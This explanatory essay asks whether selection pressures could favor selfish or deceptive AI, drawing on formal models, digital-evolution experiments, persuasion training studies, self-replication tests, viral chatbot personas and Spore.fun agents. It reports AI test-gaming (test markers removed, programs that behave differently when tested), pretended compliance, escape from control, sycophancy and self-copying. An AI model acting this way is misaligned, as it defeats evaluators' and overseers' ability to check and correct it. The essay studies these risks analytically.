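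Suppose each new version of a developer's model broke out of a sandbox, a computing environment meant to confine it, far less often in tests than the last. That would show that developers can reduce a behavior they measure. They might do it by retraining a model, which is directed variation, without choosing among rival versions.

But if the newer versions were also better at recognizing tests, the scores would be harder to interpret. A model that had stopped leaving the sandbox would get the same score as one that left it only when it saw no sign of a test, so developers who chose models by score would keep either one.

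AI developers also compete with each other. Boudry cites the writer Will Rinehart, who argues that the pressure to release new models has given companies a strong incentive to build better alignment tools. But the same pressure can also weaken safety requirements. When OpenAI updated its safety framework in 2025, it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, and to acknowledge the adjustment publicly. An airline can't relax its maintenance standards because a rival has done so, since regulators hold them both to the same rules.

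## What do mathematical models say selection would favor?

Hendrycks argued that selection would favor selfish AI, but he didn't build a formal model. The economist Tyler Cowen criticized this in a 2023 Marginal Revolution post, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* He pointed out that evolutionary biology and economics have many models, and questioned why Hendrycks had put the chance of doom above 80% before building one.

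Cowen wanted any such model to include two things. The first is that people copy and recommend the AIs that please them, so AIs should evolve to please us, at least for a while. The second is that people can use principal-agent contracts, which tie an agent's rewards to results so that it gains by doing what its employer wants. An AI that shirked completely would lose investment, and selection would then work against it.

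In several models published in 2026, whether selfish AIs win depends mostly on what gets an AI copied and how well people can see what it does.

### The full Price equation

The version of the Price equation used so far assumes faithful copying. The full version has a second term:

change in the average trait = Cov(w, z) / average w + E(w × Δz) / average w,

where Δz is the difference between an agent's trait and the average trait of its copies, and E is the average over the population. The first term is the effect of selection, as before. The second is the effect of copying errors and deliberate changes, and it gives more weight to agents that leave more copies.

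In the bookkeeping market, agents with the odd record format have a fitness of about 1.2, relative to 1 for ordinary agents. When a tenth of the agents have the format, average fitness is 1.02 and the selection term is 0.018/1.02, which is about the same small gain as before.

If the vendors' routine updates put 15% of the new odd-format copies back into the ordinary format, the second term becomes −0.018/1.02. This exactly cancels the first term, so the odd format stays at a tenth of the market. If updates reset only 5% of the copies, the odd format would level off at 70% of the market.

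Dropping a copy has a different effect from resetting it, because a dropped copy doesn't turn into an ordinary agent. The format still declines if people catch more than about one copy in six each round. But a better-hidden variant that they catch only 5% of the time has a fitness of 1.2 × 0.95 = 1.14. Its market share would pass half in the seventeenth round and keep rising toward 100%.

If the trait is fitness itself, the selection term becomes the variance of fitness divided by average fitness, which can't be negative. So if copying is faithful and each variant's fitness stays the same, average fitness never falls, a result the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1930. In the bookkeeping market, average fitness would climb from 1.02 toward 1.2. Fitness here comes only from renewals, so the average agent would become harder to leave without keeping better books.

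### AIs that design their successors

Fisher's result doesn't hold if copies differ greatly from their originals, as they might if AIs designed their own successors. Harris (2026) models this case in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*. In the model, people decide how much computing power to give each program's successors, and this amount is the program's fitness, but people don't control the successors' designs. Each program has fixed probabilities of producing various successors, and no lineage returns to an earlier design, so the possible programs form an endlessly branching tree.

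In such a tree, a program's own fitness is a poor predictor of how large its lineage will become. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. A's lineage triples in the first generation and then stops growing. B's lineage stays the same size in the first generation and then doubles in each one after that, so it overtakes A's in the third generation and is 512 times its starting size by the tenth.

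Harris calls a lineage's long-run growth factor per generation its lineage exponent, which is 1 for A and 2 for B. More exactly, it is the geometric mean, over the generations, of the average fitness of a program's descendants. A lineage with a higher exponent eventually crowds out one with a lower exponent, even if it starts well behind. A developer who looked only at each program's current performance would therefore misjudge which lineage would win.

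None of this guarantees that fitness will rise. If every program designs a single successor that is slightly worse than itself, selection has no variation to act on and fitness can fall to zero. A fall could also be temporary, since a lineage might have to pass through poor designs to reach a much better one.

Harris proves that fitness reaches its maximum if it has an upper limit and the programs meet a condition called η-locking. Every program must have some minimum chance, η, of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness as the original and produces only copies like itself. A developer who always kept some unchanged copies of every working version would roughly meet the locking condition.

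For example, suppose the limit on fitness is 2 and η is 1%. At least 1% of the offspring of unlocked programs become locked, so the unlocked population can multiply by at most 1.98 each generation. A locked line with a fitness of 1.99 will outgrow it. The same reasoning applies to levels still closer to 2, so nearly all the programs eventually come close to the limit. If fitness has no limit, the proof fails, and a large share of the population can repeatedly have very low fitness.

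### When deception pays

High fitness is good for people only if fitness measures something they want. Harris considers a case in which fitness is the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving the people who evaluate the program. If capability can contribute up to 10 and deception up to 1, a program can reach the maximum of 11 only by being as capable and as deceptive as possible. Under η-locking, selection would therefore push both to their maximum. A smaller reward for deception would slow this down but not prevent it.

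The result assumes that deception raises a program's fitness on balance, even though people catch some deceivers. If people caught enough of them, honest programs would have higher fitness, and by the same theorem selection would favor honesty. Harris also assumes that deceiving doesn't reduce a program's capability. If a program had to neglect its work to keep up a deception, the highest total fitness might involve little or no deception. So the theorem doesn't give a general reason to expect deceptive AI, but it does mean developers can't rely on selection for capability to eliminate deception.

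Harris suggests allocating resources by automated tests instead of human judgment, which would remove the reward for deceiving human evaluators. But programs could still game the tests. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* describes a coding agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine that got a perfect score by removing the markers its test used to detect made-up tool use.

### Rewarding the task and rewarding good conduct

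An automated test also selects only for what it measures. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) considers an agent that must choose between finishing a task and following a rule of conduct. For example, somebody asks it to send a document to a person who may not be authorized to see it. In each generation, the environment rewards either sending or withholding the document. All copies of the agent face the same situation, and those that make the unrewarded choice are not copied.

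Suppose the environment rewards finishing the task in 80% of generations. A single copy does best by always finishing the task. But if every copy did this, the whole lineage would die out the first time the environment rewarded good conduct. If a share f of the copies chooses the task, and each successful copy leaves m new ones, then

long-run growth = 0.8 × log(m × f) + 0.2 × log(m × (1 − f)),

which is highest when f is 0.8. With m = 2, a lineage that divides its copies 80/20 grows by about 21% per generation in the long run, and one that divides them 95/5 by only about 5%. Matching the shares to the odds in this way is known as probability matching. Much like an investor who spreads money across several stocks, the lineage gives up some growth in good times to survive the bad ones.

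Probability matching depends on the same chance events affecting all the copies. If each copy worked for its own client, and the clients judged independently, the lineage would do best by always choosing the task. Selection also favors always finishing the task in a sandbox where an automated scorer checks only whether the task is done. Brennan and colleagues write that this holds "whatever objectives the agent was built with".

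Brennan and colleagues also ask how long good conduct would last if an agent learned it from people and then moved to such a sandbox. Their idealized learner counts every past case and acts on the proportions. After 10,000 cases in which people rewarded good conduct, it would take about 10,000 contrary cases to reverse the habit. But the first violation would typically come after about 118 cases, since that wait grows only with the square root of the agent's experience. They haven't tested this on language models, but they propose an experiment that would.

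### Improving toward the wrong target

Learning and search can make a population adapt much faster than selection alone. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* simulates a population in which the best share of copies taking one action suddenly changes from 40% to 60%. At first, only one copy in 10,000 belongs to a lineage that suits the new conditions. Selection alone takes about 145 generations to recover 99% of the lost growth. This falls to about 22 generations if the other copies can learn and pass on what they learn, and to about six if they also create and test one variant of themselves in each generation.

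But this search follows whatever target the evaluator sets. If that target were 55%, the searching agents would settle on 55%, and testing more variants would only get them there sooner. Natural selection would eventually correct the mistake, because the few agents already at 60% would still leave more copies. But the correction would be slow, since being five points off slows growth only slightly. By the paper's formulas, the error the evaluator measures would shrink by more than half each generation, while the population's real loss would take about 68 generations to halve.

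This is a problem for developers who rely on test scores to measure progress, because the scores would keep improving after the real improvement had stopped.

### Restoring the AIs that helped

In the models so far, people are part of the environment and hand out rewards in fixed ways. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, let people and AIs affect each other. An AI in their model can either put everything into replicating or replicate less in order to serve people, which they call alignment.

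Selection will favor alignment only if the AIs that help people get something that the others don't. Suppose some AIs keep the power grid running. This may help every AI, including the ones that do nothing for people, but only the helpful ones spend resources on it. In that case, providing a useful service isn't enough for selection to favor them.

Shared failures can provide this. Copies of an AI may run on the same model and the same infrastructure, so a fault or a power cut could disable all of them at once. If people are more willing to restore AIs that have helped them, alignment works as insurance. Lo and Zhao calculate how many of a lineage's copies should serve people if the lineage is to grow as fast as possible:

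aligned share = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(a/h)/r.

Here p is the chance of a shared failure in any generation, and c is the share of an AI's resources that alignment uses. People restore an aligned AI with probability s, the targeting accuracy, and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. The value r is 2s − 1, a is how well AIs can restore themselves, and h is how well people can restore them. If the formula gives a negative number, the best share is zero.

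With a 2% chance of failure and a 10% penalty for alignment, 20% of the copies should serve people if people always choose correctly which AIs to restore and AIs can't restore themselves at all. If people choose correctly 95% of the time, the share drops to about 15%. Below about 86% accuracy, it is zero because people restore too many selfish AIs. It is also zero once AIs can restore themselves about a fifth as well as people can, however accurate people are.

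AIs could reach that point by investing in their own backup systems, or by becoming so numerous that people can give little help to each one.

The insurance also depends on different copies of an AI behaving differently. Lo and Zhao consider the opposite extreme, in which all the copies in a lineage act together. Selection then favors either complete alignment or none. With the same 2% and 10%, and perfect targeting, alignment disappears once AIs can restore themselves about 0.6% as well as people can restore them. Copies of the same model may well act alike, so this could be the more realistic case.

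### Who will do the checking?

Finding out which AIs deserve restoring takes time and money. If everyone benefits equally from better-behaved AIs, people who don't check do better than those who do, so checking dies out and the AIs stop being aligned. Economists call this a public goods problem. Checking can survive if the people who do it get some extra benefit, but only when enough people already check to influence how AIs behave.

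Lo and Zhao treat checking as an inherited trait, so it would disappear only over human generations. Firms that copied their cheaper rivals could stop checking much sooner. On the other hand, the model leaves out governments, which often solve this kind of problem by using taxes to pay inspectors.

People can also reward helpful AIs when nothing has gone wrong, as Cowen expected. If B is the reward as a share of an AI's normal growth, selection favors complete alignment whenever

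r × B ≥ c.

This has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with targeting (r) in place of relatedness. If people are right 90% of the time, r is 0.8, so a reward of 12.5% is enough to offset a cost of 10%. The insurance matters only when ordinary rewards don't offset the cost.

Ordinary rewards seem the more important mechanism today, because people pay AI agents for everyday work, not just for their conduct before a disaster. But Lo and Zhao assume that targeting is never worse than chance, and in the bookkeeping market it is, because clients more often renew agents that make leaving hard. More generous rewards would make this problem worse.

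Even when selection favors some alignment, it may not favor enough to keep people from dying out. In Lo and Zhao's model, aligned AIs help the human population grow, self-directed ones make it shrink, and both effects get stronger as AIs multiply. Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 random combinations of parameter values. When people offered restoration but no ordinary rewards, selection favored enough alignment for people to survive in only 2.4% of the combinations. With a reward of 20%, the figure rose to 36.4%. They chose the parameter ranges for illustration, so these percentages don't estimate the chance of human survival, but they do show how much ordinary rewards matter in the model.

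### Why harsher penalties can backfire

People can also punish bad behavior by restricting how much an AI may replicate. Lo and Zhao compare four types of AI: one ignores what people want, one complies, one pretends to comply, and one replicates where people can't control it. Complying reduces an AI's growth by 10%, pretending by 15% and escaping by 20%. People misjudge the first two types 10% of the time, so they sometimes punish an AI that complies. AIs that pretend or escape always avoid punishment.

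If the penalty takes away 30% of an AI's growth, compliant AIs grow fastest, at 0.9 × 0.97 = 0.873 of the normal rate, compared with 0.85 for pretenders and 0.73 for AIs that do as they please. But if the penalty is 90%, mistaken punishments reduce compliant AIs' growth to 0.819 of the normal rate, and pretenders grow fastest. Compliant AIs grow fastest only when the penalty is between about 12% and 56%.

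This range would be wider if people judged more accurately. If they made mistakes 5% of the time instead of 10%, compliant AIs would do best even under a penalty of 100%, though narrowly (0.855 against 0.85). The danger of harsh penalties also depends on the assumption that pretenders never get caught. If people caught pretenders more often than they wrongly punished compliant AIs, a harsher penalty would hurt pretenders more than compliant AIs.

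Alignment that people enforce may not last once they stop enforcing it. If people stopped restricting replication and then helped all AIs equally, and fully aligned AIs left 5% fewer copies per generation than selfish ones, the ratio of aligned to selfish AIs would fall to about 8% of its starting value after 50 AI generations. That many AI generations could fit into a single human generation.

### What the models assume

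The models differ in who or what decides an AI's fitness, what the next generation inherits, and whether people react.

| Model | What decides fitness | What the next generation inherits | Do people react to the AIs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bookkeeping example | Clients' renewals | The record format | Only by catching a fixed share |
| Harris | Computing power that people allocate | Whatever design the parent produces | No |
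| Brennan and colleagues | Rewards from people or an automated scorer | How often to put the task before the rule | No |
| *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* | Success in the environment | A tendency to act in a certain way, sometimes improved by learning | No |
| Lo and Zhao | Replication, plus people's help and penalties | How often to serve people | Yes, and human behavior evolves too |

People have a great deal of control over fitness in Harris's model, yet selection can still favor deception, because that control depends on how good their judgments are. This partly answers Boudry and Friederich's point that people decide which AIs to copy. But competition doesn't automatically produce selfishness in any of the models. In Lo and Zhao's model, selection favors complete alignment if people reward it accurately and generously enough.

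The models also leave out a good deal. Harris's AIs don't communicate, form alliances or merge their code. Brennan and colleagues leave out agents that manipulate their evaluators, and their agents can't stop to ask a person what to do. None of the models includes the contracts that Cowen asked for. But economists' work on contracts gives some reason for caution. As Brennan and colleagues note, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that strong rewards for something easy to measure can draw effort away from other valuable work.

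The models also don't specify whose goals, if anyone's, the favored behavior would serve. Lo and Zhao define alignment by what an AI does, not by its internal objectives. Harris considers it unhelpful to attribute intentions to the programs in the model. In probability matching, the 80/20 split benefits the lineage, but no copy has to aim for that split or know about it.

Suppose two bookkeeping agents both refuse to send a client's accounts to a stranger. Before sending anything, one checks a line in its memory about protecting clients' privacy. The other just has a habit of never writing to new addresses. If they behave the same way in every situation they meet, they will leave the same number of copies in all of these models, although only the first agent represents anything like a goal.

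## Is such selection already happening?

An AI can acquire a troubling trait without any competition. A bookkeeping agent might turn out to be able to install itself on another server, but it may never use that ability. It might also overstate its own accuracy because its developers trained it on customers' ratings, in which case training has changed one model. Of these examples, only the odd record format spread through selection in a population. Agents that had it kept their clients, so vendors made more of them.

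The two sides in PNAS mostly distinguish these three things, which people often confuse. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves. They concede that this is "not yet a consequence of evolution", but think it could lead to uncontrolled evolution. Boudry argues that a Darwinian explanation of deception would require deceptive agents to outcompete honest ones over many generations, pass on their deceptiveness, and succeed because of it.

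### Evolved programs

Some very simple programs have met a standard like this. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer in which programs copy themselves. The biologist Thomas Ray started it with a single 80-instruction program that did nothing except reproduce. Its descendants competed for processor time and for space in a memory of 60,000 instructions. They varied because copying was slightly unreliable, and Tierra regularly deleted the oldest programs and those that made the most errors. Ray never specified what a good program should look like. He kept the programs inside a simulated computer partly because programs that evolved in a real machine's code might become viruses that nobody could eradicate.

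Parasites soon appeared. One was 45 instructions long and had no working copying routine. Tierra stopped programs from overwriting one another but let them run one another's code, so the parasite used a neighbor's routine. Ray found that it could not reproduce on its own. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) explains that parasites spread because a shorter program takes less computation to copy. Hosts then evolved immunity, and other programs evolved that stole processor time from the parasites. The smallest program to appear had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the original, according to the University of Delaware's *Messenger*.

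Nobody designed the parasites, and they spread because of what they did. Lehman and colleagues report a stranger case of the same thing, in which programs evolved to behave differently when tested.

The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to study how digital organisms cope with frequent mutations, and he needed to stop them from getting faster at reproducing. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system measured the mutant's reproduction speed in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test always used the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to stop reproducing when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and reproduced quickly everywhere else.

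He then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment, which helped but didn't solve the problem. Organisms reproduced faster if they performed certain tasks, and some now performed them only part of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and if it passed, it could reproduce faster afterward. Ofria succeeded by tracking reproduction along each lineage as the experiment ran and removing any organism that would have reproduced faster than its ancestors.

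Mutant programs that were fast everywhere were deleted, while those that were slow only in the test survived and outbred their rivals. A model that behaves well only when it is being tested poses the same problem, but these programs were far too simple to have any concept of a test.

Cheating on a test doesn't always help a program spread, though. In another experiment, one program deleted the files that held the correct answers, and the faulty scoring system then gave it and all its rivals perfect scores. Since they all scored the same, selection couldn't favor the program that cheated.

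### Variation

AI agents clearly vary, but how might a harmful variant arise if nobody wants one?

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. For each text, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people, all played by another language model, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version that most of the audience preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict what the audience thought of each version.

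They found that a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. A 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. On social media, a 7.5% rise in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behavior. These increases occurred even though the models had instructions to stay truthful.

The gains are percentage points above an even split in contests with the untrained model, so a gain of 6.3% means winning about 56% of the time. The increases in bad behavior are relative, and most start from a low base. The sales and election figures pair a gain from one training run with an increase in bad behavior from another. The table shows how often GPT-4o, acting as judge, found each fault before training and after training by the second method.

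| Fault | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91% → 1.27% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70% → 7.23% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.69% → 29.87% | 23.02% → 24.97% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.66% → 4.79% | 7.78% → 5.53% |
| Encouragement of harmful behavior in posts | 1.60% → 1.86% | 0.98% → 1.37% |

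Nine of the ten rates rose. The exception was disinformation in Llama's social media posts, which fell by more than a quarter.

Something other than the faults may have won people over. When El and Zou trained Qwen by the first method, misrepresentation in its sales pitches rose by more than half, to 1.43%, but the pitches beat the untrained model's in only 50.08% of contests. Llama improved more at sales, and real people also preferred the trained model's pitches, in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). We still don't know whether they liked the false claims or just the better writing.

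El and Zou selected among drafts from the same model, keeping the ones the audience preferred. This is training on audience feedback, since nobody copied or dropped a model because of how well it sold. Such training could lead a company to produce a more deceptive variant by accident. For selection among models to take over, buyers would have to choose that variant over more honest ones, and its successors would have to be deceptive too.

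### Heredity

Copies of software have the same traits as the original, so AI agents' traits are clearly heritable. Whether agents can copy themselves is less obvious. If they can, people could lose the ability to choose which agents are copied.

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, found that 11 of the 32 AI systems they tested could, when told to, create a separate, working copy of themselves on a machine they had access to. Larger models tended to succeed more often. In some further tests, a system copied itself without being explicitly told to. The underlying models all date from January 2025 or earlier, and current ones are much more capable, so the ability is probably more common now.

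But Pan and colleagues reset the equipment before every trial, so no copy left descendants and no population formed. The copies also didn't compete, and a system that only makes exact copies of itself produces no variation for selection to act on. The result removes one obstacle to feral selection but doesn't show that any has occurred.

### A model that users wouldn't give up

The remaining condition, differences in reproductive success, is the hardest to demonstrate outside a laboratory. One possible example is GPT-4o, a chat model that OpenAI released in May 2024 and withdrew on August 7, 2025. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Adele Lopez, 2025) recounts that many users grieved as if they had lost a friend or a lover. They campaigned to get the model back, and OpenAI restored it within days.

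Flattering people may also have helped one version of GPT-4o reach the public. According to a secondhand account in *The alignment problem is upstream of the model*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, OpenAI's safety team warned in April 2025 that the new version was excessively sycophantic. But people who tried it came back more often, and OpenAI released it.

GPT-4o's return resembles a client renewing a contract, because it kept an existing model in use and created no new one. If the model came back because of its warmth, it was kept for a trait. Users' grief suggests that warmth was the reason for at least some of them, though others may only have wanted to keep a tool they were used to.

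Even then, one reprieve doesn't amount to evolution, which would require warm models to become more common and later models to inherit the warmth. One way this could happen, according to Lopez, is that future models will know that such a campaign works. They could learn this from accounts of it in their training data. But a model can know about a tactic without tending to use it.

### Personas that spread through their users

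Lopez is mainly concerned with the "personas" that some chatbots began to take on in early 2025. These characters persisted through long conversations and prompted users to spread them. Lopez searched hundreds, possibly thousands, of Reddit accounts and recorded 115 cases, but guesses that the true number is between 2,000 and the tens of thousands.

Most cases started with GPT-4o, and the number jumped in April 2025. Typically, a user would announce that their AI had "awakened" and then post long texts it had written, often about spirals and AI consciousness. Many also posted "seeds", short prompts meant to produce a similar persona in other people's chatbots. Others saved "spores", fuller records that let people restore a particular persona, sometimes on another company's model. Lopez calls a persona parasitic only if it harms the user, and doesn't assume the harm is intentional.

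Seeds look like good candidates for natural selection. They vary, and they pass on their traits fairly well. When Lopez tried a few on ChatGPT 5, about half the attempts produced the right sort of persona. One reader compared the phenomenon to a chain letter, which spreads because it contains instructions to copy it. A seed that makes people want to share it should spread more than one that doesn't.

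However, similar personas could appear in thousands of chats without anyone copying them. The users were talking to the same model, and the jump in April came soon after OpenAI updated it. Many personas seem to have arrived at the same themes independently, and some users were upset to find that other people had "their" insights. Cases also became less common in August, around the time OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. A built-in leaning in the model toward such characters could explain all of this.

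Lopez found the cases by searching public posts, which turns up personas whose users post about them. A persona that urged its user to keep quiet would be missing from the sample, however common it was. So although the recorded personas encourage posting, we can't conclude that this helped them spread.

*Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up to Lopez's post, asks what the comparison with parasites predicts. If seeds are evolving, later ones should spread better than the ones they descend from, even when people use them on the same model. Testing this would require knowing which seeds people had adapted from which, and shared symbols are poor evidence of that. For example, a comment on Lopez's post points out that an agent on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, signed its messages with the alchemical symbol for fire, which Lopez had identified as typical of these personas. The agent might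 be running on a descendant of one of Lopez's seeds, or its model might have encountered text about them.

### Agents that have to pay their way

Spore.fun, launched in December 2024, was an attempt to make AI agents evolve on the open internet. Hu and Rong followed the project for several months for *Spore in the Wild* (2025). They read the original agent's 17,214 posts, traced its descendants' transactions and interviewed two of the developers.

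Each Spore.fun agent issued its own cryptocurrency token, promoted it on the social network X and used the proceeds to pay for the computing it ran on. If the total value of its tokens reached $500,000, the agent could reproduce. If it didn't reach that target within a set period, such as 14 days, it had to delete itself. Offspring inherited the parent's settings with random changes, for example to how often they posted. The design therefore included variation, heredity and differences in reproductive success.

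The original agent had two offspring, named Adam and Eve. The second generation had six agents, the third had four, and the fourth had one. By May 18, 2025, all 13 descendants were dead and only the original was still running.

Thirteen descendants are too few to tell whether any trait spread because it helped agents survive. Hu and Rong conclude that hype did more than any of the agents' built-in traits to determine their fitness. Traders poured money into Adam's and Eve's tokens almost as soon as they went on sale, before either agent had had time to do much.

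The most impressive adaptation on Spore.fun came from programmers rather than from mutation and selection. It arose in an arms race with automated traders known as snipers, which watched for new agents and bought their tokens at launch, leaving little for anyone else. The developers responded by spreading each launch over seven possible tokens and choosing the one that the snipers had affected least. Ordinary buyers complained, so the developers changed the procedure again, and agents began to abandon any launch that looked suspicious.

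People influenced the agents in other ways too. The developers had a kill switch, and X could suspend any account. According to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), holders of a parent's tokens could vote on the characteristics and purpose of its offspring. *Conversable Complexity* (2026) describes the selection pressure as coming from the external environment, including markets and online attention, rather than from predefined benchmarks. The environment did determine which agents reached $500,000, but people had chosen that target.

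Adam and Eve also showed how quickly copies can diverge. They had identical code, but when a developer suggested giving their offspring traits proposed by the community, Adam objected and Eve welcomed the idea. Hu and Rong attribute this to chance and to the different conversations stored in the agents' memories, not to intention. If an agent passed on such a memory, its offspring would inherit something the parent had acquired, as in Lamarckian inheritance.

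Spore.fun has not taken off since. CoinMarketCap's *Spore.fun* shows the project's token 99.92% below its peak of January 2025.

Having money at stake isn't enough to produce selection among agents. In early 2026, more than 1,500 AI agents traded about $6.1 million of their users' money in a three-week contest called DX Terminal Pro. The company's press release, *DXRG.AI Announces 1,500+ Traders Just Handed $6.1M to AI Agents* (2026), describes elimination rounds, but these removed the tokens the agents were trading. It mentions no plan to copy the agents that traded best.

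### How evolvable are these systems?

Rana and Singh call their checklist an "evolvability risk assessment". They want regulators to ask whether a system could "become a lineage", as well as what it can do. They think this is urgent because of systems such as Continual Harness, in which an agent revises its own prompt, skills and memory during a single long run. An ordinary safety review takes place before release, and a week later the agent might no longer be the one that was reviewed.

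Here is how the checklist's five properties apply to the cases above:

| Case | Can it copy itself? | Do changes persist in later copies? | What produces variation? | What does the selecting? | Does it have access to the outside world? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tierra | Yes | Yes | Copying errors | Competition for memory and processor time | No |
| Pan and colleagues' systems | 11 of 32 could | Not tested | Nothing deliberate | Nothing | Only test machines |
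| El and Zou's models | No | Yes, if someone copies the trained model | Training | A simulated audience, choosing among drafts | No |
| GPT-4o | No | Only if OpenAI carries them over | OpenAI's updates | OpenAI, under pressure from users | Yes, mainly through users |
| Lopez's personas | Only with users' help | Partly, through seeds and spores | Users and chatbots rewriting prompts | Possibly users' willingness to share | Through users' posts |
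| Spore.fun | Yes, by a programmed rule | Yes | Random changes, votes and memories | The token market | Yes |

Spore.fun has all five properties, but its descendants died out in less than five months. Tierra produced parasites, immune hosts and parasites of parasites without any access to the outside world. Evolution therefore doesn't require outside access, though access affects how much harm an evolving system could do. A system could also have all five properties and still evolve very little, because the checklist leaves out other factors that affect how far selection can go, such as the number of generations and how much an agent's success depends on its traits instead of luck.

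Rana and Singh also propose specific limits on release. Agents should not be able to acquire cloud computing on their own or deploy themselves without supervision, and developers should be able to revoke any variant. Spore.fun's agents would violate these limits because they paid for their own computing and launched their own offspring. The bookkeeping agents would comply, since vendors do all the copying, but the odd record format would still spread. The limits therefore guard against feral selection much better than against unconscious selection.

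Another of their proposals, requiring developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records, would help with both. These records would show which prompts, memories, tools and settings each version inherited. A bookkeeping vendor could use them to trace the odd format from one configuration to the next and compare renewal rates with and without it, but it would still have to ask the clients why they had stayed.

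## What makes an effect a function rather than a side effect?

If the vendor asked, most clients might say they stayed because moving their records would have been too much trouble. That would explain why the odd format spread, but whether keeping clients had become the format's function would still depend on what a function is. Philosophers of biology have argued about that question for half a century, often using the heart as their example.

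A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. The noise can help a doctor detect a leaking valve, but making noise isn't the heart's function. On selected-effects theory, pumping is the heart's function because it explains why hearts exist. Animals whose hearts pumped well survived and passed on hearts like their own. The noise was a by-product of the pumping and made no difference to their survival.

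### Wright, Millikan and Neander

The theory grew out of a 1973 article by Larry Wright, which Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, credits with reorienting the debate. Wright proposed, roughly, that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. On its own, this definition is too broad. Rain runs into the sea, seawater evaporates, and the vapor falls as more rain. Producing more rain therefore helps explain why there is rain, but it isn't rain's function.

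Ruth Millikan excluded such cycles in 1984 by requiring copying and selection. *Populations of Neurons and Rocks?* (Roloff, 2023) explains that one thing is a copy of another if it has certain features because the original had them, so that a different original would have led to a different copy. A photocopy meets this definition, but a child's left arm isn't a copy of its mother's, because a mother who had lost hers would still have had a child with two arms. Genes are copies, and hearts qualify because copied genes build them.

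A trait with this kind of ancestry has the function of doing F if three conditions hold:

1. Some of the trait's ancestors did F.
2. They did F because they had certain copied features, and things without those features did F less often.
3. This connection is part of the explanation of why the trait exists today.

Bookkeeping configurations are copies in Millikan's sense, because if the original had used an open format, the copies would have too. If earlier agents with an odd format kept more clients than their rivals did, and vendors made more of those agents as a result, then the format in today's agents has the function of keeping clients.

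Karen Neander's 1991 version, quoted in *Proper Function and Recent Selection* (Schwartz 1999), refers to genes. In her account, a body part's function is whatever parts of its type did that helped the organism's ancestors and led natural selection to favor the genes behind it. For agents, the configuration would have to take the place of the genes.

Theories of this kind also make sense of explanations that seem to put an effect before its cause. Biologists say that zebras have stripes because stripes deter biting flies, though stripes can't deter anything until they exist. *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* (Garson, 2016) explains that the relevant flies are those that earlier zebras' stripes deterred.

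A trait can malfunction because its function depends on its history, and its present condition may prevent it from performing that function. A deformed heart is for pumping blood even if it has never pumped any. If the odd format's function is to keep clients, a copy that a bad update has made readable by other programs is defective, even if its client is pleased. The cheap converter from the earlier example causes a different kind of failure. Like healthy lungs under water, the format is intact, but the conditions in which it used to keep clients are gone.

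A function in this sense needn't benefit anyone else, and the trait needn't be common. About 1% of male ruffs, a kind of wading bird, look like females, and Garson notes that their unusual features still have functions. Similarly, a format that selection holds at a tenth of the market, even though updates keep removing it, could have a function, just as a dominant format could.

By this standard, software acquired functions long before AI agents existed. When Ofria's digital organisms stopped reproducing during tests, the function of stopping was to help them pass the tests, even though Ofria did not want them to pass.

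Scientists sometimes use the word "function" more loosely. *Generalized Selected Effects Functions and Ecology* (Dussault and Bouchard, 2025) points out that when ecologists call a species a pollinator, they usually want to explain how an ecosystem works, not why the species lives there. A vendor could likewise say that the odd format "functions" to steady its income, even on the day the format first appears. Selected-effects theory concerns the stricter sense, which separates functions from side effects.

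### Selection for and selection of

The philosopher Elliott Sober introduced a distinction that helps separate functions from side effects. There is selection *for* a trait if having it causes individuals to survive and reproduce better, and selection *of* a trait if individuals that have it do better on average, for whatever reason. *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (Sober 2008) discusses a toy that sorts marbles through round holes. If all the round marbles are red and all the square ones are some other color, only red marbles get through. There is selection of redness, but only because the toy selects for roundness.

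The arithmetic market is a real example. When tokens cost money, there was selection for short answers. Selection of wrong answers was only a side effect, because payment did not depend on accuracy.

The odd format's hold on clients could be a side effect too. Perhaps the developer who devised the format also wrote a faster way of matching invoices to payments, and put both into the same configuration. If clients renewed because of the speed, the format spread only because it was bundled with the faster method. Biologists call this hitchhiking when a gene spreads because it lies next to a favored one. Alternatively, the format itself might make the agent fast, because compact records take less time to search. Then the format's function would be to speed up the work, and its hold on clients would be a side effect, like the heart's thump.

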